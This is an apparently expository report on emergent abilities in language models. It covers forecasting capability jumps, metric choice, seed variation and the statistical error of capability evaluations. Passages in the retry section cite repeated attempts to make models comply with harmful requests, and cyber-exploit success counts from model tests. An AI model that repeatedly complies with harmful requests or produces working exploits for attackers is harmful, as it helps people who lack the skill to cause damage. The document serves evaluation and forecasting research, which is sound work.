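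Hu and colleagues also found tasks that did not fit the formula. They tested eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, such as writing dates in a strange format. On five of them, success rates rose smoothly but faster than the formula allows, as if α increased with model size. Better resolution made these gains visible early, but extending the formula from the small models would still have underestimated the larger ones. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models had no successes even after 100,000 samples, which left too few points to judge the curve.

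Multi-step reasoning cannot easily explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if every step follows the formula, the whole task improves at the formula's pace or more slowly, because the hardest step limits it. They suggest that a model has several internal mechanisms for the same task, and that as the model grows, one that starts out worse but improves faster takes over. A curve with two such mechanisms fits the data better, but it has more adjustable constants. They call their test of this idea superficial, and each task had only 20 questions.

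### When a rare success is enough

A tool that works once in a thousand attempts is useless for most purposes. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. With k independent attempts, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 0.1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a 95% chance in 3,000. The same arithmetic sets the tester's upper bound. Ten failed runs cannot rule out a 26% success rate, and at that rate an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time.

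*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this kind from Anthropic's tests. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded at turning software flaws into working attacks. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, so a test of ten runs would very probably have recorded no successes. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

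The same report shows that repeated attempts can be cheap. Mythos Preview made about a thousand runs searching the OpenBSD operating system for unknown flaws, at a total cost of less than $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The search was practical because software can check automatically whether a reported memory error is real.

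Retries help less when a model's chance of success varies widely from problem to problem. Brown and colleagues found that Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. With the same 0.02% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 86% of them in 10,000 attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a long tail of very low success rates, both for Pythia on mathematics problems and for attempts to make leading models comply with harmful requests. Retries may therefore gain an attacker almost nothing against a single fixed target, but they help an attacker who can choose among many targets, because a few of those will be easy.

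An attacker must also be able to recognise a success. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% after 100 samples to 98.4% after 10,000. But two common ways of choosing an answer without knowing the solution improved accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied programs checked by incomplete tests, where each new attempt might produce a faulty program that passes. When such errors were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero. A beginner following a model's advice in a laboratory is probably closer to this case than to the Firefox one, since mistakes may not show for days and each failure uses up time and materials.

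The effect of a failure can also depend on how much progress it erases. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2024 test in which two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones in a longer task. They calculated how many further attempts at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, because it then needs four successes in a row, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of success at each milestone is never higher in real use than it was in the test, even after many attempts.

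## Is the smoother metric the right one?

Schaeffer and colleagues made some jumps disappear by giving credit for partly right answers. One objection is that users and attackers often have no use for a partly right answer. Another is that researchers get no warning from a smooth score that they look for only after the jump.

### When only the whole answer counts

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, agrees that some jumps vanish under softer metrics but thinks they can still matter. If you ask ChatGPT for 15 + 23, you want 38 and nothing else. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he sees little point in giving it partial credit and thinks any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. He adds that researchers improve whatever their benchmarks reward, so the benchmarks should reward what people want.

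Quanta Magazine's example of 100 + 278 supports the opposite intuition, since 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34. But Wei has a point about arbitrariness. The answers 376 and 978 each have one wrong digit, so a score that counts wrong digits treats them alike, although one is off by 2 and the other by 600. A score based on numerical distance would rate 376 far higher, and neither score is obviously the right measure of the ability to add.

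Brando Miranda, who wrote the 2023 paper with Schaeffer and colleagues, answered this objection in an interview with the website AIhub. He said that schools don't mark people this way. A pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, because one mistake doesn't show that the pupil can't do mathematics.

Partial credit of this kind can measure a real skill. On random pairs of four-digit numbers, a model that adds every column of digits correctly but never carries would get about 64% of the columns right but only 17% of the sums. The column score correctly shows that the model has learned part of addition, but not how close it is to learning the rest. If a larger model then learned to carry, its score for whole sums would jump from 17% to 100%. Partial credit would make that jump smaller but wouldn't remove it, since the column score would still rise from 64% to 100%.

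Which score matters also depends on who will use the model's answer. An experienced programmer can repair a program that almost works, but a beginner may be unable to do anything with it. Similarly, an expert attacker may profit from a model that gets most of the way, while an attacker who relies on the model entirely needs the whole attack to work. Exact match is the better metric for that second attacker. Miranda advises knowing which metric you care about and looking for a more stable one that stays close to it.

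Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, makes a philosopher's version of the objection, that changing the metric does not change the fact that a model has acquired an ability. That is true, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that large models can do things that small ones cannot, but they deny that the change has to come as a surprise. A smooth metric supports their claim only if it helps people predict the change.

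### Smooth progress towards an unknown point

Wei calls a smooth metric "very significant" if it makes a more important all-or-nothing score predictable. But when he wrote his reply in 2023, he had seen no substantial evidence of such a metric. In his own data, loss had improved among small models that still scored at chance, but this had not enabled him to predict when the scores would rise. He therefore left open whether someone could use the loss and accuracy of several small models to forecast a large model's loss, and then translate that loss into an exact-match score.

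Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised a similar doubt in Quanta Magazine. The 2023 paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

A metric can improve smoothly without letting forecasters predict when a model will succeed at a task. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives the analogy of an athlete in training, whose jump height rises steadily while their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. A coach who measures jump height could probably forecast when the athlete will clear the hurdle, because the coach knows how high it is. With a language model, the forecaster can measure the loss but often doesn't know what loss the task requires until some model has succeeded.

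The same post also points out that many real tasks need several parts to go right. People may not know what those parts are before anyone has solved the task, so they would have no smooth component scores to follow. Even if they could perfectly forecast the next model's loss, they might not know which tasks that model could do that one trained with a tenth of the computation could not.

Even when a forecaster knows the required loss, small errors in the trend become large errors in the predicted model size at which the loss reaches that level. In the earlier derivation, with independent errors and 20-token answers, the model gets half of its answers entirely right when its loss per token falls to about 0.035. Suppose that a small model has a loss of 1 per token, and that the forecaster has to judge from small models how fast the loss falls with size.

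| Exponent α in the loss formula | Size at which exact match reaches 50%, relative to the small model |
|---|---|
| −0.4 | about 4,500 times as large |
| −0.5 | about 830 times as large |
| −0.6 | about 270 times as large |

The loss falls smoothly in all three cases, but a forecaster who is unsure whether the exponent is −0.4 or −0.6 cannot predict the required model size to within a factor of 16. More data or tests of models closer to the crossing point would narrow that range, but the smoothness of the curve alone does not.

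### Where multiple-choice scores lose the trend

In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues, with a larger team, examined why multiple-choice scores are so hard to predict when loss is not. They used five model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve well-known benchmarks. For every question, they followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score:

1. The calculation starts with the log likelihood of the right answer, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer out of everything it could write.
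2. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself.
3. Dividing this by the total probability of all the listed options gives the right answer's share.
4. Accuracy is 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

After each step, the researchers calculated the correlation between each question's score and training computation across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means that every increase in computation came with a better score.

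On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start of the chain. Undoing the logarithm didn't change the rank correlations, since it leaves the models in the same order. But after the third step, only about 40% of questions still had a correlation above 0.75. The share was about the same for the Brier score and lower still for accuracy. The other benchmarks showed much the same pattern.

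The wrong options cause the problem, because dividing by the total brings their probabilities into the score, and these don't necessarily fall as the model improves. The invented figures below show what can happen on one question with four options.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 1% | 8% | 5% |
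| Probability of the other two options, together | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Right answer's share of the listed options | 50% | 29% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

The probability of the right answer doubles at each step. But the medium model also assigns much more probability to one wrong option, so the right answer's share among the options falls and the model gets the question wrong. The height of the hurdle changes from model to model because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

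In the real data, the probabilities of the right and wrong options usually rose together as training computation increased. This is plausible because a model may learn that a question calls for the name of a planet before it learns which planet. But for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude.

The Brier score cannot fix this because it is calculated from the shares in step 3, which no longer follow computation closely. It removes the cut-off in step 4 but does not use the original probability of the right answer. In the table, the Brier score gets much worse and then recovers, as accuracy does.

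The later results qualify the 2023 paper's claim that continuous metrics produce "smooth, continuous, predictable changes", because they show that a metric can be continuous without being easy to predict. They don't contradict the finding that the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps.

Fluctuations in the probabilities of the wrong options also don't necessarily cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one unlikely wrong option to another doesn't affect accuracy, but moving the same amount to a wrong option that is nearly as likely as the correct one can make the model's answer wrong. A forecaster who knows only the average probability of the wrong options can't tell these cases apart.

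The fall in correlation at the last step is partly unavoidable, because accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1. If the seven smaller models in a family of eight fail a question and the largest gets it right, the rank correlation is only 0.58, even though no smaller model outscores a larger one. Scoring answers as 0 or 1 cannot explain the drop from 90% to 40%, which occurs while the scores are still continuous.

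The study diagnosed the problem by analysing whole model families at once, and did not test whether the largest models' results could be predicted from the smaller ones. The researchers acknowledge that a useful method should identify turning points well in advance. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every option of every question, but leave open whether anyone could extend those trends accurately. Their results apply only to multiple-choice tests scored from probabilities, because a test where the model writes its own answer has no listed wrong options to cause this particular problem.

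### What has happened to Wei's open question

Several groups have since tried to forecast all-or-nothing scores from smoother quantities. Meta did this for Llama 3, using almost exactly the two steps that Wei described. It forecast the likelihood of the right answer from training computation, then converted that likelihood to accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared this approach with forecasting accuracy directly from training computation. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the accuracy of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much computation as the largest in the fit. Their direct formula has the same shape as the one Hu and colleagues used for success rates, with computation in place of parameters. The direct forecasts were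 off by about 2% of the true score on average, and the two-step forecasts by more than 6%. The smooth quantities tracked accuracy very closely in the data used for fitting, but errors in the first step grew in the second.

The direct method can predict how far a score will climb once it has started rising, but it doesn't help much with Wei's question of when a flat score will start to rise. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to models that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They also found that forecasts became reliable only beyond a certain amount of training computation, which differed from task to task.

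A forecast also depends on which smooth quantity the researcher chooses. In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), forecasts based on the likelihood of the right answer had a typical error of about 18 percentage points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 31 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Using a loss that weighted some tokens more than others reduced these errors to about 4 and 8 points.

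*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* used the likelihood of a worked reference solution to forecast the success rate on 128 problems from GSM8K. The fitted constants relating the two barely changed, even when the data came only from models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's training computation. The forecasts' errors were still similar to those of forecasts from computation alone. On a harder set of mathematics problems, one of the constants was steady over only about a hundredfold range of training computation. Anyone who has not yet trained the large model must also forecast its likelihood, which is the first of Wei's two steps.

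Performance on hard tasks is the most difficult to forecast, because floor effects leave no trend to extend. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, get around this by showing the model an expert's solution and measuring how well it predicts each token. A model that could never produce the solution may still predict the next step from the previous ones. They used the early part of one model's training to forecast its accuracy on ten tests after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from general loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computation. But their method was the most accurate of the three on only five of the ten tests, and these were fairly easy multiple-choice tests. They did not try such forecasts on hard reasoning problems, and they did not test the method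 on tasks where a model has to act over many steps, as in a simulated cyber attack.

It is also unclear how often a usable trend exists. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple function of loss on only 18 of them (39%). On others, performance jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as loss fell. That share comes from one set of experiments, and better methods might raise it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that well-chosen metrics reduce these irregularities but do not eliminate them.

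A trend may not even hold across versions of the same test. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Lourie and colleagues found that performance rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clear trend in another's. The two groups used different model designs and question formats, and one offered fewer answer choices.

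## Which jumps remain under a continuous metric?

Some abrupt gains remain when researchers replace all-or-nothing scores with probabilities or losses. On a few broad tests, scores stay at chance up to a certain point and then climb gradually. Narrow skills can change faster. A model may go from near-complete failure to success in a short stretch of training, or succeed with one random seed and fail with another.

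### Scores that stay flat and then bend

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues compared test scores with training loss (the average error in predicting the training text) rather than with model size. They trained three models of the same design, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, using the same mix of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and gave the copies twelve tests.

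Models with equal losses scored about equally well, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K. On these, models of all three sizes did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each. These stayed close to chance on the same four tests, so no one could have predicted the later improvement from their scores.

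Accuracy has a cut-off, so the bend could have come from the scoring. Du and colleagues therefore rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the bend remained under both. The Brier score did improve before the bend, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. If each of the four options is correct equally often, a model that always assigns all its probability to option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always spreads it evenly scores 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 can mean only that a model has stopped being overconfident. Only a score below 0.75 shows that it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

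Du and colleagues make the same argument about LaMDA, whose jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score. They worked out what a model would score on each task by giving every option equal probability, and concluded that only the largest LaMDA model did better. If they are right, the smooth improvement among the smaller models was mostly progress towards equal probabilities, and the ability still appeared only in the largest model. But they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had calculated the scores. They assumed that each score had been divided by the number of options, because one published value seemed too low otherwise.

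This is better evidence of unpredictability than of sharpness. Du and colleagues describe the pattern with a simple formula, where η is the loss at which improvement begins:

performance above chance = f(loss) if loss is below η, and 0 otherwise

The function f can start at zero and rise slowly, and on these tests it did. But forecasters learn η only once a model has passed it. Other developers can't use the value of 2.2 either, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. The continuous metrics covered only the two multiple-choice exams. GSM8K was scored by exact match, which could make slow early progress look flat.

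*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) suggests why a score might stay flat for so long. Wu and Lo tested 56 published models on six multiple-choice tasks, using a continuous score based on the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options. The score still rose sharply on MMLU and a set of arithmetic questions, but it rose smoothly on Persian-QA, a set of questions in Persian.

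They then sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the smaller models had done on them. On the hardest questions, scores fell with scale before rising. On the easiest, they rose, fell and rose again. These movements roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat even though the models' answers were changing. One hard question asks between which temperatures heat "doesn't flow". The smaller models gave the correct option the lowest average probability, 18%, and gave 29% to an option that would be right without the word "doesn't".

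The sorting may explain part of this pattern. A question counted as easy if the small models favoured the right option, for whatever reason. If small models share a bias unrelated to the right answer, it will help them on some questions and hurt them on others, and their average will stay near chance. The movements within the groups would then be real but would not be early signs of knowledge.

Wu and Lo also tried to forecast the rise by fitting one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the bend, and averaging the two. On MMLU this method predicted the rise, while an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy missed it. But they had located the bend by eye from the full data, and they chose curves flexible enough to reproduce the shapes they had already seen. The smaller models' answers may well have contained a warning, but it is less clear whether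 anyone could have recognised it beforehand.

### The same recipe with another random seed

Most studies of scale train one model of each size, but training also involves chance. The random seed determines a model's initial parameter values and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds.

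Their main task was long addition. They trained transformers on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, so that a model had to learn a method that also works on longer sums. To make this easier, they had the models write each answer backwards and gave them markers for the position of each digit. They used 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models generalising well to the longer sums and others doing badly. A counting task, with 250 seeds per size, gave a similar split.

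Such clusters can produce a jump. Suppose a successful model scores 90%, a failed one scores 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many seeds | Most likely score of a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 4 | 65% | 60% | 90% |
| 5 (largest) | 90% | 82% | 90% |

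A developer who trains one model of each size sees only scores of 5% or 90%. There is a 63% chance that the five scores jump once and never fall. The jump is most likely to come between the third and fourth sizes, but it could easily come one size earlier or later. In about a third of cases, a larger model scores worse than a smaller one.

No change of metric would remove this jump, because each model has either learned the method or not. The chance of success rises smoothly with size, though, and researchers could extrapolate it if they could run enough seeds. Even at the smallest size, where the most likely score shows no sign of the ability, a batch of 20 models would include at least one success 64% of the time.

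Zhao and colleagues found much the same in their real data. On the addition task, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain model size, while the average accuracy and the share of models above 20% accuracy changed more gradually. On the counting task, they could pick out one seed whose scores jumped as the model grew and another whose scores rose almost linearly.

Exact match could have created the two clusters, since one wrong digit spoils a 40-digit sum. The researchers therefore used a continuous error score. For each sum, they took the model's loss on the digit that it predicted worst, and then averaged over all the sums:

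error score = average over all sums of the largest loss on any token

They used the largest loss because mistakes were rare, and averaging over all the digits would have hidden a single wrong one. The addition models still fell into two clusters. On the counting task, the failing models were more spread out, but they still formed a visibly separate group at some sizes. This is good evidence that the clusters are real, because loss has no upper limit and so doesn't force poor models into a group, whereas exact match scores them all near zero.

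The experiments also suggest that there is a real size threshold. Successful addition models first appeared abruptly at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. Zhao and colleagues regard this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most seeds still failed at these sizes, so someone who trained one model per size would probably have seen only failures there and placed the threshold too high.

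Larger models were not always more likely to succeed. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range as the researchers made the models wider, and then recovered. The successful models kept improving throughout, but fewer seeds succeeded in the middle of the range.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took a finished Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the training data, most copies scored close to 0%. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above. When MMLU made up more than 20% of the data, every copy scored around 25% or better. A version with 1.5 billion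 parameters consistently reached that score with only 10% MMLU.

Guessing would score 25%, so the copies that scored near 0% were failing to give a valid option at all, rather than choosing wrong ones. The clusters differed mainly in answer format and much less in knowledge of the subjects. Counting right answers does not fully explain the clusters, because they also appeared when the researchers measured loss on MMLU. For the 10% mixture, a test of how far results depart from the nearest distribution with one peak gave p < 0.001. Loss on ordinary training text showed only one smooth peak, so a developer watching that loss would not have noticed that some copies had failed.

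The Qwen clusters do not explain the bend that Du and colleagues found, although both appeared on MMLU. Du and colleagues' models started at 25%, the score expected from valid but uninformed answers, and rose from there. The Qwen split lies between 0% and 25%. The multiple-choice format itself cannot explain the bend either, because scores improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. Du and colleagues think the difficulty of the questions matters more.

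The 80 copies also shared everything that Qwen's developers had trained into the other layers, so they were not independent models. Full retraining might give a wider or narrower spread.

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence and one that moves the main auxiliary verb, which is correct in English. The test used sentences on which the rules disagree. Models with three layers scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. With six layers, most of the models trained from 80 random seeds scored 100% and some scored 0%, because the larger models consistently applied one rule or the other. When the researchers varied the training data instead of the model's size, even the average over all seeds jumped from near 0% to 80%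 once a tenth of certain training sentences favoured the correct rule. Averaging over seeds therefore does not always give a smooth curve.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues found less variation. In that study, abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training across random seeds, although some runs differed substantially. Chance may affect some skills much more than others.

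### Inside a single training run

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the moment when a model learns a skill. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size and many copies saved throughout training. The tasks were simple, such as repeating a string of numbers, continuing a numbered list, and choosing which of two names should complete a sentence.

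On the string task, all ten models at the two largest sizes succeeded by the end of training, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied between models of the same size. In each model that learned it, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low for a long time, then rose steeply between two consecutive saved copies, which are 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. The score covers a single token, so small errors cannot multiply over a long answer.

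Steady progress can still be hard to see when the metric is probability. If the probability of the correct token rises from 0.01% to 1%, the loss on that token halves, but the line barely moves on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%. The steep rise at the end is real, since the model goes from almost never choosing the right token to usually choosing it, but the model may already have been improving while the line was flat.

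Baherwani and colleagues then examined what had changed inside the model. Transformers contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on when it predicts the next one. The researchers recorded where each head attended in the first copy that solved a task. They then ran the previous copy, which still failed, but made selected heads attend to the same places and left the rest of the network unchanged. When they changed the 16 heads with the most influence on the answer, the earlier copy's probability of the correct token rose by about as much as it would have in the next 1,000 steps.

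The earlier copy could evidently already use the right information once it attended to the right tokens. This ties the jump in the score to a particular change in the network, which most studies of emergent abilities can't do. It doesn't show how fast that change happened, because a gradual shift of attention over 1,000 steps would have given the same result and nobody saved the copies in between.

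In one artificial task, the input was a row of 16 zeros and ones, and each output depended on three of them. As a one-layer model trained, its loss on each output stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, at different times for different outputs. In one case, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads went from attending almost evenly to all the inputs to attending to the relevant ones. When the researchers pushed the heads towards the relevant inputs from the start, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately. In a second artificial task, learning became more abrupt as they lengthened the input, although the pattern the model had to find stayed the same. These drops are clearly real jumps, because loss has no cut-off and the researchers could follow it closely. But they come from artificial tasks in which the main difficulty is finding the right inputs.

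*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an older example from ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that language models learn to continue a repeated sequence during a narrow window of training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Even the overall training loss shows a small bump at that point. When the researchers altered the network so that the necessary mechanism could form more easily, one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. The Pythia copies are about 2 billion tokens apart, so a change of this length would span only one or two of the intervals between them.

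Grammar shows a similar mixture of separate gains and a smooth overall loss. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to correct and incorrect versions of a sentence. The continuous score is the difference between their logarithms:

margin = log P(grammatical) − log P(ungrammatical)

For most of the grammatical patterns, the margin and accuracy rose over the same stretch of training, and different patterns improved at different times. The overall training loss fell smoothly and did not indicate when the model would learn any particular pattern. The improvement therefore extended beyond the moment when a sentence pair passed the cut-off from wrong to right. This is evidence of a real change in the model, though not necessarily a very abrupt one.

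Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes without deciding beforehand which skills to test. They trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and measured its loss on each output digit every 20 steps. They then grouped the loss curves by shape, because digits with similar curves might depend on the same skill. This separated the digits by position, such as tens and hundreds, but not by whether they needed a carry. In the group with the most carries, only about half the digits needed one.

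They then split each change in loss by the direction in which training had moved the model's parameters. When they clustered the digits this way, 97% of the digits in the purest cluster needed a carry. Some of these partial loss curves changed sharply while the ordinary loss on the same digits looked smooth. A model with 40 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, showed similar changes for particular grammatical constructions.

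This supports the idea that smooth learning can consist of many small jumps, but the evidence that these jumps are abrupt is weaker than the word "breakthrough" suggests. Kangaslahti and colleagues place a breakthrough at the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The changes that appear only in the divided loss are also not jumps in ability that a tester could observe, because the model's loss on the digits themselves was still falling smoothly.

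The weakest evidence comes from Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare-like text letter by letter and found a sudden change in its vocabulary that did not appear in the loss. One of their measures was the number of correctly spelled words. This is another exact-match metric, because a word counts only if every letter is right, so steady improvement in predicting letters could produce at least part of the jump.

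### From small networks to frontier models

The largest models in these experiments show the gentlest changes. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, Du and colleagues found bends followed by gradual improvement. The steepest rises occur in models with fewer than half a billion parameters, on skills as simple as repeating a string. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Du and colleagues warn that new tipping points are not guaranteed at larger scales.

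Seed effects are even harder to carry over to frontier models. On most tasks, larger models succeeded more reliably, so today's frontier models can presumably repeat a string whatever their seed. The seed could still matter for tasks at the edge of their abilities, which are the ones that hazardous-capability tests try to find. But a frontier developer cannot train a hundred copies of its largest model to check. If a model fails such a test, another model trained the same way with a different seed might have passed.

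Zhao's monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* proposes a demanding standard for claims of abrupt gains. The gain should still appear under a continuous metric, when easy and hard questions are analyzed separately, and with different prompts. Researchers should also look for changes inside the model before the visible jump. No experiment described here meets the full standard for a broad ability. The Pythia study has a continuous metric and a plausible mechanism, but its main results come from one prompt per task.

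That choice of a single prompt affects how sudden the jump looks. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts for the same copying task, the same model learned to complete them at different times, so a score averaged over all the prompts would have risen more gradually than the score on any one of them. Most models relied on some of the same attention heads for different prompts, so the prompts shared part of a mechanism.

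The same averaging happens on a larger scale in broad tests. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each needing a different skill, and a model learns each skill instantly at a random moment in training. Each new skill adds only one percentage point. In any tenth of the training run, the score would rise by about 10 points, typically give or take 3, so the overall increase would look gradual.

The averaging fails if many questions depend on one shared skill. Among the Qwen models, for example, a copy that couldn't give a valid option failed questions on every subject at once. Something similar might explain why tests as different as MMLU and GSM8K began to improve at about the same loss, though nobody has identified what skill they might share. A broad test can therefore jump, but only if most of its questions need the same skill.

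A smoothly rising total score can also hide a jump in the skill that matters most for safety. If a model suddenly learns the one skill needed for three questions on a 100-question test, its score rises by three points, about as much as chance variation might produce. Yet the model could now enable someone who lacked only that skill to cause harm.

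## How much of the difference between two models is sampling error?

Sampling error is the chance variation in a score that comes from using a limited number of items and runs, where an item is one question, task or simulated network. For example, a model that gains three points on a 100-question test may be more capable, or it may have guessed three more answers correctly by luck. Tests of hazardous capabilities often have few items, so this variation can be as large as the differences that testers are looking for.

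### The standard error of a pass rate

The standard error describes how far a score typically lands from the value that endless testing would give. For a pass/fail test with n independent items and one run on each, it depends only on n and on the true pass rate p:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that passes half of all items, the standard error is 10 percentage points on a test of 25 items, 5 points on 100 items and 1 point on 2,500. Halving the error takes four times as many items. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, so a score of 50% on 25 items is compatible with any true rate from about 30% to 70%.

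Existing benchmarks with fewer items also have larger standard errors. Across the models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the median standard error was 1.6 points on a knowledge test with 500 questions, 3.3 points on a science test with 198, and 4.0 points on a test of misaligned behaviour with 100 decisions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends printing the standard error beneath every score. He complains that AI developers usually put the highest number in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance.

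### Items and runs

When a model makes several runs at each item, its score varies for two reasons. Some items suit the model better than others, so the score depends on which items are in the test. The model may also pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Miller separates the two, with K as the number of runs per item:

variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

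The standard error is the square root of this variance. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra items shrink both. The table uses an example from Miller in which the model's true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the possible items. The variance between items is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs is 1/6.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
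| 10 items, 1 run each | 10 | 15.8 points |
| 10 items, 10 runs each | 100 | 10.0 points |
| 10 items, unlimited runs | unlimited | 9.1 points |
| 100 items, 1 run each | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 items, 10 runs each | 1,000 | 3.2 points |

Running 100 items once each gives twice the precision of running ten items ten times each. Even unlimited runs on ten items would leave an error of 9.1 points, because those ten may happen to be unusually easy or hard for this model.

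Which standard error to use depends on the claim. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish a model's success rate on a fixed set of tasks from its success rate on the wider population of tasks that the set is supposed to represent. In this illustration, with ten fixed tasks and ten runs of each, the standard error for a claim about those ten tasks is only 4.1 points, and more runs can make it arbitrarily small. For a claim about attacks on company networks in general, the standard error is 10.0 points.

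Even the larger figure may be too small, because the formula assumes that items are drawn at random from the wider population, when testers actually choose them deliberately. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative choice of items. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that a suite with few tasks may also miss part of the range of difficulty.

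An AI agent's score can vary considerably from run to run, even when the agent and the tasks stay the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports the results of running each of several agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which was typical, testers would need about nine full runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably.

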